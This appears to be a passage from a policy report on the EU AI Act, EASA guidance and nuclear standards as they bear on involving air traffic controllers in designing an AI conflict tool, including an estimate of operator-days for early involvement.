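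Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. An employer could comply by informing them shortly before the system enters service, when it is too late to influence the design.

The duty was due to apply from August 2026. The Council of the EU gave final approval to a package of amendments in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the package postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

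Article 26(7), the duty to inform workers, probably does not apply to the conflict tool. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, but not in air traffic control. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by the EU's main aviation safety law. Instead, Article 108 requires lawmakers to take the Act's technical requirements into account when they write new aviation rules, including those for air traffic management. These requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2, and include data, risk management and human oversight. The duty to inform workers is in Section 3, which Article 108 does not require lawmakers to take into account.

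IFATCA's 2026 report correctly describes aviation legislation as included in the Act's high-risk systems, but controllers do not gain all the rights the Act gives other workers. A grid company whose AI tool counts as a safety component will have to inform its operators, but an air traffic service provider with a conflict tool will not have to inform its controllers, at least under this article.

The duty could still apply to other AI in the same control room. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes systems that evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks according to their individual behaviour. If the provider used AI to score each controller's responses to advisories, it would have to tell the controllers and their representatives first.

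Other EU laws require some employers to consult staff. Directive 2002/14 covers decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation. It applies to businesses carrying out an economic activity, so some state-run air traffic services may fall outside it. Regulation 2017/373 requires air traffic control providers to consult controllers or their representatives while developing a roster system, to reduce fatigue. EU aviation law is less explicit about consulting controllers on the tools they use to keep aircraft apart.

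### Aviation and nuclear guidance

EASA is writing the aviation rules that will put the AI Act's technical requirements into practice. In November 2025, it formally proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists human factors among the areas the proposal covers and gives the consultation period as three months. EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking include the existing regulations on air traffic management, ground equipment and controllers' licences. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA was moving towards requirements for each area of aviation.

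EASA's Concept Paper, its technical guidance on AI, gives the clearest recommendation on involving users. Issue 02, published in March 2024, advises the applicant (the organisation seeking approval) to involve end users' representatives in planning, design, validation, verification and approval. The applicant should also document their involvement and how it took their input into account. A single simulator trial would not satisfy this advice, because involvement should start at the planning stage. But the applicant chooses the representatives and may reject their suggestions, so the process is documented consultation rather than joint design.

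EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and accepted comments until 12 August. It builds on Issue 02 and adds guidance on more advanced automation, including operations where the human is remote or absent. A project that relies on the wording about user representatives should check it against the final version. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, an EASA presentation given while NPA 2025-07 was open for comment, still described the same objective as covering whether the concept of operations is acceptable. A concept of operations describes who does what with the system, so controllers would have most to contribute to it before design begins.

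Under EASA's classification, the applicant must also state who is in control. The conflict tool would be Level 1B, because it supports the controller, who makes the decision and acts on it. At Level 2A, the system can act automatically, but the user can check and override everything it does. At Level 2B, it takes some decisions with relative independence while the user supervises. A system is classified by the highest level it can reach, so a tool that resolves conflicts by itself only at night would have the higher level all day. The classification helps determine which parts of the guidance apply, so the applicant needs to settle the level early. Controllers could usefully take part in discussing the level, and that discussion would be close to the one IFATCA is asking for.

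Regulators may not always check whether operators were involved. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for them to ask about AI systems, including whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. None of the questions is about which operators the applicant consulted, or when.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safety requirements for nuclear plant design in SSR-2/1, which calls for experienced operating staff from similar plants to be actively involved in the design process as far as practicable, so that designers consider future operation as early as possible. The IAEA's guide SSG-51 (2019) gives recommendations on human factors engineering in plant design. Neither document automatically binds a country, but national regulators can adopt their contents as rules.

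| Rule or guidance | Who should act | Main duty | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Employers that use high-risk AI | Inform staff before use | Law, from December 2027 for listed uses |
| Directive 2002/14 | Employers above a minimum size | Inform and consult on major changes to work | Applies through national law |
| Regulation 2017/373, on rosters | Air traffic control providers | Consult controllers on the roster system | Law |
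| European employers' and unions' process | Service providers and unions | Inform, consult and negotiate effects on staff | Voluntary |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Organisations seeking approval | Produce human factors evidence and document users' involvement | Guidance |
| IAEA SSR-2/1 and SSG-51 | Nuclear plant designers | Produce human factors evidence and involve experienced operators | Depends on national rules |

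NUREG-0711, the US nuclear review guideline, also focuses on evidence. ISO 9241-210 calls for users to take part throughout the design process, but it is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. None of these documents gives operators a veto over a design. Controllers who want to share the decision will probably need a written agreement with their employer, as the FAA's controllers had for DSR.

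### How many operator-days an early programme needs

Early involvement is easier to negotiate if the project team can say how much time it needs from controllers. The following estimate covers work on the conflict tool for one group of sectors, over the 18 months before the full simulator trial. It assumes a panel of six controllers and counts every session as at least half a day, because rosters rarely allow someone to leave for just an hour. The durations are also assumptions, and a provider should replace them with its own.

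| Activity | Who takes part and for how long | Operator-days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem and dividing the work | 6 controllers, 2 days | 12 |
| Explaining decisions during replays of traffic | 6 controllers, 1 day | 6 |
| Requirements workshops with paper prototypes | 6 controllers, 3 half-days | 9 |
| Wizard-of-Oz sessions | 6 controllers, 1 day | 6 |
| Checking recordings and labels | 2 controllers, 5 days | 10 |
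| Judging the model's early output | 6 controllers, 3 half-days | 9 |
| Part-task trial with 40 advisories | 6 controllers, half a day | 3 |
| Hazard sessions at the concept and design stages | 3 other controllers, 2 half-days | 3 |
| Reviewing the design for training needs | 1 instructor, 4 days | 4 |
| Meetings with staff representatives | 2 representatives, 6 half-days | 6 |
| Preparation and cancelled sessions | 25 percent of the 68 days above | 17 |
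| **Total** | | **85** |

If a controller works 200 days a year, 85 days is about 28 percent of one controller's time over the 18 months. The full trial takes another 32 days of controller time, because eight controllers each spend one day in training and three days on runs. Observation adds no days because the controllers are doing their normal work.

The number of sector groups has the largest effect on the estimate. If a second group works very different traffic, the project should repeat the activities that involve the whole panel, which raises the total to about 141 days. A panel of four in a single group would reduce the total to about 66 days but would be more likely to miss a problem that only some controllers have.

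Published projects have used much less time. CODA's three workshops in Toulouse took about 20 hours of experienced controllers' time in total, and DAC-FLOW's three rounds would have taken at most 27 hours if each participant attended one session per round. Both sets of sessions covered only part of the work in the table, and neither project was preparing a tool for immediate use. Still, 85 days is probably more than most managers expect to provide.

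A late change to the tool can take up more of controllers' time than early involvement does. If the tool changes after the training course and all 300 controllers need an extra day of training, the provider loses 300 controller-days. An early programme of 85 controller-days would break even in controllers' time if it reduced the chance of this by 28 percentage points. With two sector groups, the reduction would have to be 47 points. The calculation leaves out the developers' time, any delay and the safety benefits, and nobody has measured how much early involvement reduces the chance of such a change.

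If the provider can spare only 30 days, the project could keep the concept workshop, the replays, the review of early output and the hazard sessions. Together these take exactly 30 days, with no allowance for cancellations. Former controllers could do much of the checking of recordings, and the team could try out the display with fewer people. Dropping the concept workshop to save time would be a mistake, because that is where controllers can still say they would rather have help with the phone calls.
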